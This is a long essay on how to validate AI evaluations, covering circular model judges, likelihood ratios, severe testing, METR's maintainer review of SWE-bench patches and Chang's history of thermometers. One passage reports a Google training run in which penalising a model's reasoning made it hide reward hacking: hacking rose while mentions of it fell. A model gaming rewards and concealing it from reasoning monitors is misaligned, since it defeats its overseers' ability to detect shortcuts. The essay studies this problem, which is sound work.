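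The same jury then made the same mistake as Nemotron's verifier on Problems 3 and 6. Using a jury from a different model family removes errors that come from one company's training, but not errors that come from something all the companies share, such as the same textbooks and websites, or a missing marking scheme. If two markers each miss 10% of gaps independently, both will miss only 1%. But if they miss the same gaps, both will still miss 10%, and their agreement will make the marks look more reliable.

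The company's name is also a poor guide to how much two models have in common. Of the eight incorrect proofs that one specialised version of Nemotron accepted, the other specialised version rejected six, while the ordinary model rejected only two. Two models from one company can catch many of each other's errors if their training differs enough. Evaluators can measure how much two judges' errors overlap by counting how often both make the same mistake on proofs that experts have marked.

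Researchers who evaluate search engines met this problem early. They traditionally pay people to label documents as relevant or irrelevant to a query, then score each search system by how high it ranks the relevant ones. Language models can produce these labels far more cheaply. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, point out that many search systems already use a language model to rank their results. Labeling documents for the test and ranking them for the user are the same task, so if one model does both, the system gets a high score for agreeing with itself. Clarke and Dietz cite search systems deliberately built to exploit this by using model judgments as their last ranking step. They argue that close agreement between model and human labels may only show that the model is a good ranking method.

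Clarke and Dietz also re-examined a result that had seemed to settle the matter, a correlation of 0.89 between rankings of 75 systems from model labels and from human labels. When they removed the weaker systems step by step, the correlation fell to 0.51 by the time only the top 20 were left, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *DoGMaTiQ*. This kind of correlation depends on how many pairs of systems both rankings put in the same order. Without ties, 0.89 means the rankings agree on about 94% of pairs, and 0.51 means they agree on about 75%. So model labels reversed roughly one pair in four among the best systems, which are the ones people most want to compare.

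That fall does not by itself prove circularity, because any imperfect judge has more trouble with systems that are close together. A second group of human assessors would probably also agree less about the top 20. But the fall shows that a high correlation over a wide range of systems is weak support for a claim about which leading system is best. Anyone who cites "0.89 agreement with humans" for a model judge should say how close together the systems were.

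Li and colleagues, including Dietz, tried to build an automatic evaluation that resists circularity. Their method lists the facts a good report on a topic should contain and scores each report by how many of them it includes. They warn that circular judging can happen by accident when a system and its judge use the same model or similar instructions. They tested their method for this weakness and found that it held up when they both used a model from another family and took every fact from a source document. Their evidence is for the two measures together, so it doesn't show that changing the model family is enough.

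The source documents help because they give the judge something to check against that no model wrote. Even so, the method's ranking of systems correlated at 0.73 with the ranking from human-written lists of facts, but at only 0.51 with the ranking from marking done entirely by people.

### What the system was trained or selected on

Two models with separate jobs can pick up the same blind spot from the same training data. NVIDIA trained one specialised version of Nemotron on 414,890 model-written examples, including 58,543 attempts at proofs and 236,360 verdicts on proofs. This version then both wrote and judged proofs at the IMO. If the examples contained a bad argument and a verdict marking it correct, the model could have learned both to make that argument and to accept it.

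Moshkov and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 twice, first to mark the proofs they used to follow the other specialised version's progress in training, and later as a member of the jury. This could have been a serious problem if they had chosen the version that GPT-5.5 marked highest and then used GPT-5.5 to measure how good it was. The jury's rules reduce the risk because a proof's score is the lowest of the three marks, not the average. A high mark from GPT-5.5 can't raise the score unless its assessment also leads the other judges to raise their marks. That is possible only when the judges differ by more than two points and mark again after reading one another's assessments.

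The researchers used the 30 development problems to decide how to combine the three versions of the model, and the jury gave the finished system 188 of 210 points, or 90%, on those problems. At the IMO, the same jury gave it about 76%, and the official score was 71%. Most of the drop is probably due to harder problems, but the 90% is also inflated because the researchers selected designs that did well on the development problems. This selection didn't inflate the IMO result, since nobody at NVIDIA had seen the exam when they settled the design.

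Ospanov and colleagues had a similar overlap when they trained two small models to mark proofs. The training examples were flawed proofs that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with marks from Claude. After training, the smaller model's weighted kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.35 when it was given the marking scheme, but the researchers measured this on proofs and marks from the same Claude pipeline. The model may have become better at marking, or it may have learned what kinds of error Claude tends to introduce. Some evidence supports the first explanation, because experts who checked 50 of Claude's proofs mostly agreed with its marks, with a kappa of 0.78. Testing the model on the 48 solutions with human-made errors would distinguish the two explanations more directly.

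In October 2026 Google reported a case in which training changed the evidence of a model's behaviour without improving the behaviour itself. Developers train models partly by rewarding good results, and models sometimes earn the reward through shortcuts instead of doing the task properly, which is known as reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch such shortcuts. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

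Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words to do with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Anyone who measured shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have concluded that training had greatly reduced them. But features of the model's solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so a person who relied on the model's own account could have caught at most 89% of the hacks at the start and 64% at the end.

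Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the fall. The run was small and was not used for any released model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

The written reasoning was the common source here, because the penalty acted on it and developers also use it as evidence of honesty. Google could see the problem only because it also had the solutions themselves as evidence. A developer who reports that a model now takes fewer shortcuts should therefore say whether the training could have changed the evidence without changing the behaviour.

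## Checking whether the result could have counted against the claim

The 61% drop in words about hacking was weak evidence of better behaviour, because Google's penalty on the written reasoning would probably have caused the drop whether or not the behaviour improved. Any claim that goes beyond a score can be checked the same way, by estimating how likely the score would be if the claim were false. If the score would be almost as likely as if the claim were true, even a high score gives little reason to believe the claim.

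### The likelihood ratio

To put a number on this, an evaluator can divide the probability of the score if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Statisticians call the result a likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it:

odds after = odds before × P(score if claim true) / P(score if claim false)

Suppose an evaluator gives even odds to the claim that a system has strong mathematical reasoning, and the system then scores high on a set of published problems. A system with strong reasoning would score this high with probability 0.9, and one without it with probability 0.6.

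A weak reasoner could easily have a 0.6 probability of scoring high if it might have trained on the problems. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it did, and that it would then score high 90% of the time, compared with 15% if it had not seen them. Its overall probability of scoring high is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60. If a strong reasoner would score high 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and a high score raises the evaluator's belief in the claim from 50% to only 60%. If the problems are unpublished and the probabilities are 0.85 for a strong reasoner and 0.15 for a weak one, the ratio is about 5.7 and belief rises from 50% to 85%.

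| | Published problems | Unpublished problems |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a high score if the claim is true | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Chance of a high score if the claim is false | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Likelihood ratio of a high score | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| Belief after a high score | 60% | 85% |
| Belief after a low score | 20% | 15% |

As the last row shows, a low score on the published problems would have cut belief from 50% to 20%, a much larger change than the high score produced. A test that models may have memorised is therefore still useful for ruling systems out.

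The 0.6 is an estimate, and two evaluators may put it at 0.3 and 0.8. But to estimate it, they have to list the ways a system could have scored high without the ability, and they may find that this list is what they really disagree about. The number also depends on the claim. Secret problems, like those of the IMO, make a high score unlikely for a system that relies on memorised answers, but not for one that is excellent at olympiad problems and mediocre at other mathematics.

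### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built a theory of evidence around this idea. Her minimum requirement, set out in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), is that people have no evidence for a claim if they have done nothing to rule out the ways it may be false. She calls a result that fails this requirement "bad evidence, no test". The fuller version in *Severe Testing* (2025) requires that the data agree with the claim and that the claim would have been very unlikely to pass the test so well if it were false.

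One of her examples is a set of trials at Duke University, which more than 100 patients joined between 2007 and 2010. A statistical model was to predict which chemotherapy would work for them. Developers usually test such a model on data they set aside while building it. A student at Duke complained that the developers had kept only the samples that fitted the model best and had removed over half of the originals. When researchers at another cancer centre kept the data used to build the model properly separate from the data used to test it, the model predicted no better than chance. The model's predictions did match the data used to test it at Duke, but the developers would have found a match for almost any model.

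Severity requires more than a high likelihood ratio, because a ratio may compare the claim with only one rival. Mayo takes an example from her critics, in which somebody sees a single white swan. This is impossible if all swans are black, so the ratio in favour of "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black" is infinite. But seeing one white swan does almost nothing to rule out that 30% of swans are white. Benchmark claims can seem well supported for the same reason. Any decent score is far more likely from an expert reasoner than from a system that guesses at random, but few people think the system is guessing. The denominator of the ratio has to cover every serious way the claim could be false, weighted by how plausible each one is.

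Mayo also objects that the ratio stays the same however the researchers collected the data. Many Bayesian statisticians think it should, because in their view the evidence lies entirely in the observed data. Mayo thinks we also need to know how often the method would have produced such a good result by mistake.

This dispute matters less than one might expect to someone reading a benchmark announcement. For the developer who announced the best of ten runs, the relevant chance of a perfect score was 60%, not the 9% for a single run. A Bayesian who knows about the ten runs can agree, since the data are that the best of ten was perfect. The two sides differ more when a developer invents the claim after seeing the results, for example by running a system on 40 benchmarks and then announcing a special talent for whatever the best three have in common. Mayo would object that such a search nearly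 always finds something. A Bayesian would need a different objection, such as that the claim had low odds to start with.

### Glymour's condition

The philosopher Clark Glymour asked how scientists can use a theory to test a part of that same theory without arguing in a circle. His answer includes a condition that Vogel's driver fails: some possible result must have counted against the hypothesis. The philosopher van Fraassen, in *Theory Comparison and Relevant Evidence*, illustrates it with a theory made of three equations:

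- A = x + u
- B = u − z
- C = x + z

Scientists can measure A, B and C, but not x, u or z. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives A − B = x + z, so if all three equations are right, C must equal A − B. If A is 3 and B is 4, then, given the first two equations, a value of −1 for C supports the third equation, while a value of 1 would have refuted it. The scientists used two of the theory's equations to test the third, and the third could still have failed the test.

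Van Fraassen also quotes Glymour's historical example. Seventeenth-century astronomers could confirm Kepler's first law of planetary motion only by using his second, and the second only by using the first. This sounds like the circular pair of sentences about benchmarks and reasoning, but the astronomers could have found the planets in the wrong places, whereas Roxanne's gauge could never have contradicted her belief about the tank.

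An evaluator may use strong models to check a benchmark and the benchmark to check models, as long as some pattern of answers would have counted against the claim. Weaker models beating stronger ones would be such a pattern, but Gwiazda and colleagues' filter removes it in advance.

Glymour's condition is easy to meet, though. The test on published problems in the example above meets it because the system could have scored low, yet a high score raised belief by only ten points. The condition rules out worthless evidence, but we need the likelihood ratio to measure how strong the remaining evidence is.

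### What the score settles in an identity case

"The system scored 35 out of 42" passes these tests. Provided that the organisers added and reported the marks correctly, the observed score of 35 was certain if the claim is true and impossible if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is infinite and the score proves the claim. A score of 34, which the coordinators might have awarded, would have refuted it.

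This certainty does not carry over to an explanation of the score. One person might think the system reasons well, and another that it recognises familiar types of problem. If both explanations made a score of 35 equally likely, the ratio of those likelihoods is 1, and the score gives neither person a reason to change their mind. The statistician George Barnard, whom Mayo quotes, pointed out that there is always a rival hypothesis on which "things just had to turn out the way they actually did". That hypothesis gives the score of 35 a probability of 1, which is higher than any serious explanation can give it, but nobody should believe it. A good fit with one score is therefore a poor reason to prefer an explanation.

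### Evidence that separates the explanations

To choose between explanations, an evaluator has to find results that the explanations predict differently. The table shows the predictions of three common explanations for a high mathematics score.

| Further evidence | The system reasons well | It recognises familiar problems | It is good at the test format |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same problems with new numbers or wording | Score holds up | Score falls | Score holds up |
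| Reasoning tests in another format | High scores | High only if those problems are familiar too | Low scores |
| Tests in the same format that need little reasoning | No close link with the first score | No close link | Close link |
| Later results on new work | Good | Poor | Poor |

No row reliably separates all three explanations. For example, an evaluator who only rewrites the problems cannot tell reasoning from skill at the format, so a claim about reasoning needs more than one kind of evidence.

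For the first row, Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, suggest adding digits to the numbers in a mathematics problem or swapping unimportant details, because these changes have little effect on people but may have a large effect on models. The altered problems may also be harder, as new test items sometimes are, so it helps to try them on people or on models that cannot have seen the originals.

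They also describe a confounder of the kind in the third row. Many benchmarks ask for answers in JSON, a strict format for structured data, so a model that is bad at producing JSON could appear incapable of many other tasks. They recommend a baseline that tests only formatting. This provides discriminant evidence, because scores on a reasoning test should not closely follow scores on a formatting test. If they do, the reasoning test partly measures formatting.

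Convergent evidence comes from measures that should agree, so someone has to specify those measures first. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* proposes starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. The theory describes several broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and processing speed. Reasoning covers narrower tasks, such as continuing a sequence, solving syllogisms and planning. People who are good at one broad ability tend to be good at the others. If an evaluator writes down these expected links before testing, the results can contradict them.

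But this theory is about people. If a model does well at syllogisms and badly at working memory, the reasoning benchmark may be faulty, or reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in language models than in people. The paper accepts that the network for language models may differ from the human one. That is reasonable, but if an evaluator revises the network after every surprising result, then once again nothing can count against the benchmark.

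Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, found measures that should agree but did not. Their tool searches more than 20 benchmarks for questions relevant to a particular use. They used it to find questions about Hinduism and ranked models on them. Some of the top models on a multiple-choice test of Hindu knowledge came nearly last when the questions asked them to complete a passage.

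Anyone who had called those models "knowledgeable about Hinduism" because of the multiple-choice test would have reason to withdraw the claim, but not to trust the other ranking. The passages came from HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and completing a passage that mentions Hinduism may take very little religious knowledge. Two measures that disagree can't both be good measures of the same thing, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is bad.

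### Why agreement between benchmarks can be weak support

Developers often report high scores on several reasoning benchmarks. Suppose there are five, and a strong reasoner is 1.5 times as likely as a weak one to score high on each. If the results are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which raises belief that the model is a strong reasoner from 50% to 88%. But if the questions from all five were in the same training data, a weak reasoner that passed the first test would probably be about as likely as a strong one to pass the other four. The first result would then raise belief to 60%, and the other four would barely change it.

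A shared format can also make two tests agree. If half of the variation in each test's scores comes from skill at multiple-choice questions, and the other half comes from a different, unrelated ability for each test, the scores will correlate at 0.5 even though the tests have only the format in common. Tests written by the same people can agree too, because the writers are likely to favour the same kinds of problem in both and may make the same mistakes in the answer keys.

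It can be hard to tell how varied a set of evidence is. Van Fraassen asks whether Franklin's kite, balloons that stick to a wall, St Elmo's fire and the shock two lovers feel when they kiss on a rug are a broad range of phenomena or a narrow one. They look very different to someone who has never heard of electricity. Five benchmarks on law, chemistry, chess, grammar and arithmetic may look just as different even when their scores depend mostly on one thing.

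Model size is a strong candidate for that one thing. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis from February 2026, Ryan Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logical deduction, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The correlation between two tasks averaged 0.64, ranging from 0.11 for a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars to 0.93 for two tasks that both involve recalling details from a list. After he removed the part of each score that a model's size predicted, the average fell to 0.48.

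He then compared three ways of estimating the abilities behind the scores:

- Factor analysis, the standard method in psychology, looks for hidden abilities that would explain the correlations. It found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks share and tended to rise with model size.
- A method from research on scaling laws, which predict performance from size, compresses the scores into a few components but makes no allowance for measurement error. Its first component also followed size.
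- Kearns's own "structured capabilities" model lets size influence several hidden capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some error in each task.

In his model, three capabilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first mattered most for simple tasks such as counting objects, the second for tasks that require some grasp of meaning, such as recognizing sarcasm, and the third for tasks with many steps.

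The new model did better than factor analysis on two standard measures that reward a close fit and penalise complexity. Kearns also tested whether it could predict scores on a task he had left out. He fitted each method to the lower-scoring 80% of models on that task and predicted the scores of the rest. His model had a smaller error than the scaling-law method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). One task, about sequences of events in time, accounts for roughly 70% of the difference in average error.

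Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size, which factor analysis had mistaken for a general ability. His results support this less clearly than he suggests. He also ran a factor analysis that left size out and only replaced the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. It split the dominant factor in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change of curve seems to explain most of the split.

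Subtracting the effect of size is also debatable. If larger models score higher because they reason better, removing the effect of size removes some of the reasoning too. The remaining correlation of 0.48 may not reflect shared ability either, since all 19 tasks were multiple choice and came from the same collection. The thesis is good evidence that high correlations between benchmarks are not enough to establish a common ability, but much weaker evidence for the three capabilities it proposes instead.

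### Patches that pass tests and patches that people accept

Outcomes outside the test are often the hardest evidence to collect, but they can be very informative. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real problems from open-source software projects and runs automatic tests on the code changes, or patches, that it writes. In practice, a project maintainer also reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the main code, so a score of 60% does not necessarily mean that the model can resolve 60% of such problems outside the benchmark.

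In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches from five models, without telling them who or what had written each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic pass rate, and METR estimates that they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Some patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written.

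Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The gap is 24 points with this adjustment and 35 points without it.

The 68% is uncertain, and METR's error margins don't account for this. By the Wilson formula, 32 acceptances out of 47 are compatible with a true rate from 54% to 80%. At 54%, the gap would shrink to roughly 16 points, which would still be a serious problem for anyone who reads the benchmark score as a success rate.

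Other features of the study could have biased the result in either direction. The maintainers knew that the patches had passed automatic tests, and METR asked them to overlook missing test code, both of which helped the models. But the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse.

The models also had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after the maintainer's comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models lack the ability to write acceptable patches. Its result counts against the claim that a model resolves 60% of real problems at the first attempt, but the model might still resolve 60% with some feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may well do better. METR saw signs that the maintainers' acceptance rate was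 rising more slowly than the automatic pass rate, but the difference was no longer significant when METR looked only at the best models of their time.

### Coding activity and finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. It then measured output at several stages, including lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes), pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) and releases of new versions.

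| Increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated |

In the paper's main result, which adds up the three kinds of tool, commits rose by about 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. If commits were a good measure of finished software, releases should have nearly tripled as well.

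The comparison between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair because agents working alone can add commits but cannot release software. Without them, commits rose by 145%, still almost five times the increase in releases. The effect on releases also varied widely between tools. Among agents that work alongside the developer, Claude Code raised releases by 29%, while the estimates for GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero.

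Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the new software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

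These results count strongly against using commits, and even more so lines of code, as a measure of finished software. They give much weaker evidence about why the gains shrink. Demirer and colleagues favour the explanation that people still have to review, test and release what AI writes, which delays the rest of the process. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer adds that some of these bottlenecks are technical tasks that AI isn't good at. Demirer and colleagues suggest that use of new apps is flat either because the extra apps are poor or because nobody has time to discover the good ones, but their data cannot separate these explanations.

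### The objection that outcomes have causes of their own

An evaluator might reply to both studies that real outcomes are too messy to judge a model by. Maintainers turned down almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. Releases depend on managers, reviewers and deadlines, and downloads depend on advertising and luck. A model could write excellent code without improving any of these figures.

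Noise makes a result less informative, but a noisy result can still be more informative than a noise-free one from a weaker test. In the earlier example, the probability of a good result on the unpublished problems was 0.85 if the claim was true and 0.15 if it was false. If random errors reverse the result one time in five, those probabilities become 0.71 (0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2) and 0.29. A good result would then raise belief in the claim from 50% to 71%, compared with 60% for the noise-free score on published problems. Evaluators can also measure the noise, as METR did with the human patches, or reduce it by collecting more cases.

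Other causes are a bigger problem than noise, because more data won't remove them. Suppose human bottlenecks are so severe that releases would rise sharply only 30% of the time even if a model were an excellent programmer, and 10% of the time if it were not. A sharp rise would increase the probability that the model is an excellent programmer from 50% to 75%, while the absence of one would reduce it only to 44%. Under these assumptions, disappointing release figures are weak evidence against the model, and citing them as proof that AI can't program is the same kind of mistake as citing a benchmark score as proof that it can.

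Developers often adopt new tools during busy periods, so their output might have risen anyway. As a comparison, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to adopters of GitHub Pro, a paid subscription that they treated as having no AI features, and Docker, a tool for packaging software. Both groups were more active at first. In the long run, GitHub Pro had no effect on commits and Docker was associated with a rise of 23%, compared with 109% for AI agents working alongside the developer. Busy periods could therefore explain some of the increase in commits with AI agents, but probably not most of it.

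The evaluator also has to choose an outcome that suits the claim. A maintainer's verdict on a single patch is a fairly direct test of whether a model can fix a bug, and app downloads are a very indirect one. But if the claim is that AI will give the public more useful software, it covers the effects of reviewers, deadlines and users' limited attention. Someone who makes that claim cannot dismiss flat usage figures by blaming those factors.

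## What to do when no independent standard exists

A maintainer can say whether a patch works, and a mathematician can say whether a proof is correct, but nobody can inspect a system's reasoning ability so directly. To check whether a test measures reasoning, an evaluator has to compare it with something else that might reflect reasoning, such as a second test, which people can doubt for the same reasons as the first. If the two disagree, the evaluator doesn't know which one is wrong, and even if they agree, both could be wrong in the same way.

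Scientists once had this problem with temperature. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells the story in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). It is encouraging because they developed very good thermometers without ever finding an unquestionable one to start from.

### Choosing a thermometer without a thermometer

A liquid thermometer works because liquids expand as they warm. Its maker marks the liquid's level in freezing and boiling water, then divides the distance between the marks into 100 equal steps. The steps are correct only if the liquid expands evenly, and different liquids expand differently. When a mercury thermometer reads 50 °C, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer 26, according to *Inventing Temperature*, NYU's lecture notes on Chang's book. To find out which liquid expands evenly, someone would have to compare each liquid's volume with the true temperature, which would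 require a thermometer already known to be right.

Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "relating to laws"). Someone wants to know a quantity X that they can't observe, so they infer it from an observable quantity Y using a law, X = f(Y). They can test the law only by comparing values of X with values of Y, but the law is their only source of values for X. An evaluator who infers reasoning ability (X) from a benchmark score (Y) has the same problem.

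In 1772 Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, tried to test thermometers without having one he already knew was accurate. He mixed equal amounts of freezing and boiling water and assumed the mixture would settle halfway between the two temperatures. On his scale water froze at 0 degrees and boiled at 80, so the mixture should have been at 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury because it came closest.

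De Luc's calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat whether the water is cold or hot. John Dalton rejected this assumption in 1808 and argued that mixtures end up warmer than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy's theory of heat implied that mixtures end up cooler than De Luc had calculated. Settling the question by experiment would have required a thermometer that everyone trusted.

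The French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, set himself a more modest task. He did not try to prove that any thermometer was right, only to find out which types were inconsistent:

1. He took one type of thermometer, such as mercury in glass.
2. He compared thermometers of that type that differed in a detail that should not affect the temperature, such as the kind of glass.
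3. He checked whether they gave the same reading in the same conditions.
4. If they did not, he rejected the type.

The last step relies on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property cannot have two values in the same situation. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath read 354 and 360.5, at least one of them must be wrong. These are some of Regnault's readings in degrees Celsius:

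| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the mercury readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Air thermometers, which infer temperature from the pressure of enclosed air, did much better. Regnault compared two that held air at different densities, with pressures of 763 and 583 millimetres of mercury at the freezing point. Up to about 340 °C, they never differed by more than 0.29 degrees. He decided to use only air thermometers above 100 °C.

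Granados Mateo points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault had not proved that air thermometers were correct, only that they were more consistent than their rivals. Agreement is necessary, because instruments that contradict each other can't all be right, but it is not sufficient, since broken thermometers that always read 20 would agree perfectly. Two types of thermometer could also each be consistent and still disagree with each other, and Regnault's test would give no reason to prefer either. This was a real possibility, because a thermometer he filled with a different gas differed from the air thermometer by up to 2.95 degrees.

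### Using an imperfect standard to build a better one

Regnault used a mercury thermometer inside his air thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes, so he relied on the type of instrument that his own experiments discredited. According to NYU's notes, Chang considers this acceptable because the tubes held so little air that an error there would hardly affect the result, and because mercury thermometers were reasonably good at the moderate temperatures in the tubes.

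Chang calls the general pattern epistemic iteration. Researchers start with a standard that they know may be faulty, use it to build a better one, and then correct the first with the second. For example, people first judged heat by touch. Early thermoscopes had no numbers but could show that one thing was hotter than another, and people trusted them because they mostly agreed with touch. Later, people used thermoscopes to show that touch can be wrong, as when the same lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one.

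The later lectures in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* describe a problem Daniel Fahrenheit met that shows how the correction can work. He wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the vessel also warmed or cooled the mixture. He could avoid this by first bringing the vessel to the mixture's temperature, but that was what he was trying to find out. Chang's solution is to guess, measure the mixture, set the vessel to the measured temperature and repeat.

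Suppose the liquids alone would settle at 60 °C, and the vessel contributes a tenth of the total heat capacity. If we first guess 50 °C and start the vessel there, the mixture settles at 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59 °C. Repeating the experiment with the vessel at 59 °C gives 59.9 °C, and repeating it at 59.9 °C gives 59.99 °C. With a first guess of 0 °C, the results are 54, 59.4 and 59.94 °C. Each round removes nine-tenths of the error, so the answer soon depends on the liquids rather than on the guess.

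Roxanne would have concluded that her fuel gauge was right whatever it showed. Iteration can instead lead scientists to reject the instruments they started with, as Regnault did after relying partly on mercury thermometers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes Chang and van Fraassen's argument that scientists could not say what temperature is without a way to measure it, or what counts as measuring it without some idea of what it is, so they improved both answers together. This looks like a vicious circle only if one insists that knowledge must start from something beyond doubt. "The foundation is never indubitable, the foundation is provisional," Chang said in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*.

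Repeating the mixing removes the vessel's error but not the thermometer's, so a thermometer that reads two degrees too high would still lead to 62 °C after any number of repetitions. That is why scientists also compared instruments that work in different ways. In the nineteenth century, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, and all of them gave about −40 °C. Any of these instruments could have been wrong at such a low temperature, but they were unlikely to be wrong by the same amount, because they relied on gas pressure, the expansion of alcohol and an electric current respectively.

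### What agreement between versions of an AI test would show

An evaluator could check a reasoning test the way Regnault checked thermometers. Several teams would write versions of the test from the same description, using different problems, wording, answer formats and graders. The evaluator would then compare the same systems on every version, as with the two IMO papers. The test fails if some systems do much better on one version and others do much better on another, and the differences are larger than chance would explain.

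If different versions of a benchmark give similar scores, those scores reflect something more general than performance on one set of questions, and memorised answers or lucky wording are unlikely to explain them. This agreement is good evidence that a system can solve problems of that kind, but much weaker evidence that it reasons, because every version could share a flaw that lets a system score well without reasoning.

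Agreement is harder to interpret for AI than for thermometers for two reasons. First, the models being measured can adapt to the test. Developers train models on overlapping data and optimise them for known benchmarks, and Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that either practice can make scores rise together. Second, a test can be consistent for some models and inconsistent for others, as the comparison of GSM8K with GSM1k showed.

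Second, Regnault assumed that temperature was one property with one value, so he could treat disagreement as error. Reasoning may not be a single property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt doubt whether a single number can measure concepts such as poverty without losing part of their meaning. If reasoning is like poverty, two sound tests could rank systems differently because they measure different parts of it.

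Even a single test involves assumptions about what ability is. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that evaluators already rely on a theory when they treat a score as evidence of capability, but rarely state it. They describe several that psychologists and educators use for people:

- In classical test theory, a score is a person's true score plus random error. Most AI benchmarks assume this when they report the average over all questions.
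- In item response theory, some questions reveal more about ability than others. Two models that each get half the questions right can therefore receive different ability estimates, depending on which half.
- In cognitive diagnostic models, ability is a list of separate skills. Working out 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction, so someone who can only add should get it wrong, unless they guess.

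Jo and Wilson do not think any one of these theories is always best, and they want evaluators to say which one they are using and why. They warn that all of these theories treat mistakes as mostly random, whereas a language model's mistakes often depend on the wording of the question, the model's settings and the surrounding text. A benchmark usually has only one wording of each question. If its writers' style suits one model, adding more questions in that style will make the average score more precise but not more accurate.

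Item response theory is also somewhat circular. Evaluators need to know which models are strong to see which questions separate strong models from weak ones, and they need the questions to see which models are strong. They estimate both together from the same answers. This is a legitimate form of iteration, and the answers may not fit the theory. But if they do fit, this shows only that the questions form a consistent scale, as Regnault's air thermometers did, not that the scale measures reasoning.

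### What a map of related abilities would add

Temperature measurements were easier to validate because scientists knew a lot about how temperature relates to other things. They could check a thermometer against the pressure of a gas, the freezing point of mercury and eventually the theory of heat. A nomological network would provide similar checks for reasoning by setting out which abilities should correlate with it, which should not, and which tests reflect each ability.

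*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* proposes a procedure in four steps:

1. Draw the network. For example, reasoning consists of tasks such as continuing a sequence, and it should be related to working memory but not to emotional intelligence.
2. Build a benchmark for each task, and check that it agrees with other benchmarks for the same task.
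3. Combine the task benchmarks into a weighted score for each ability, and check whether the scores of many models are related as the network predicts.
4. Where they are not, revise the benchmarks or the network.

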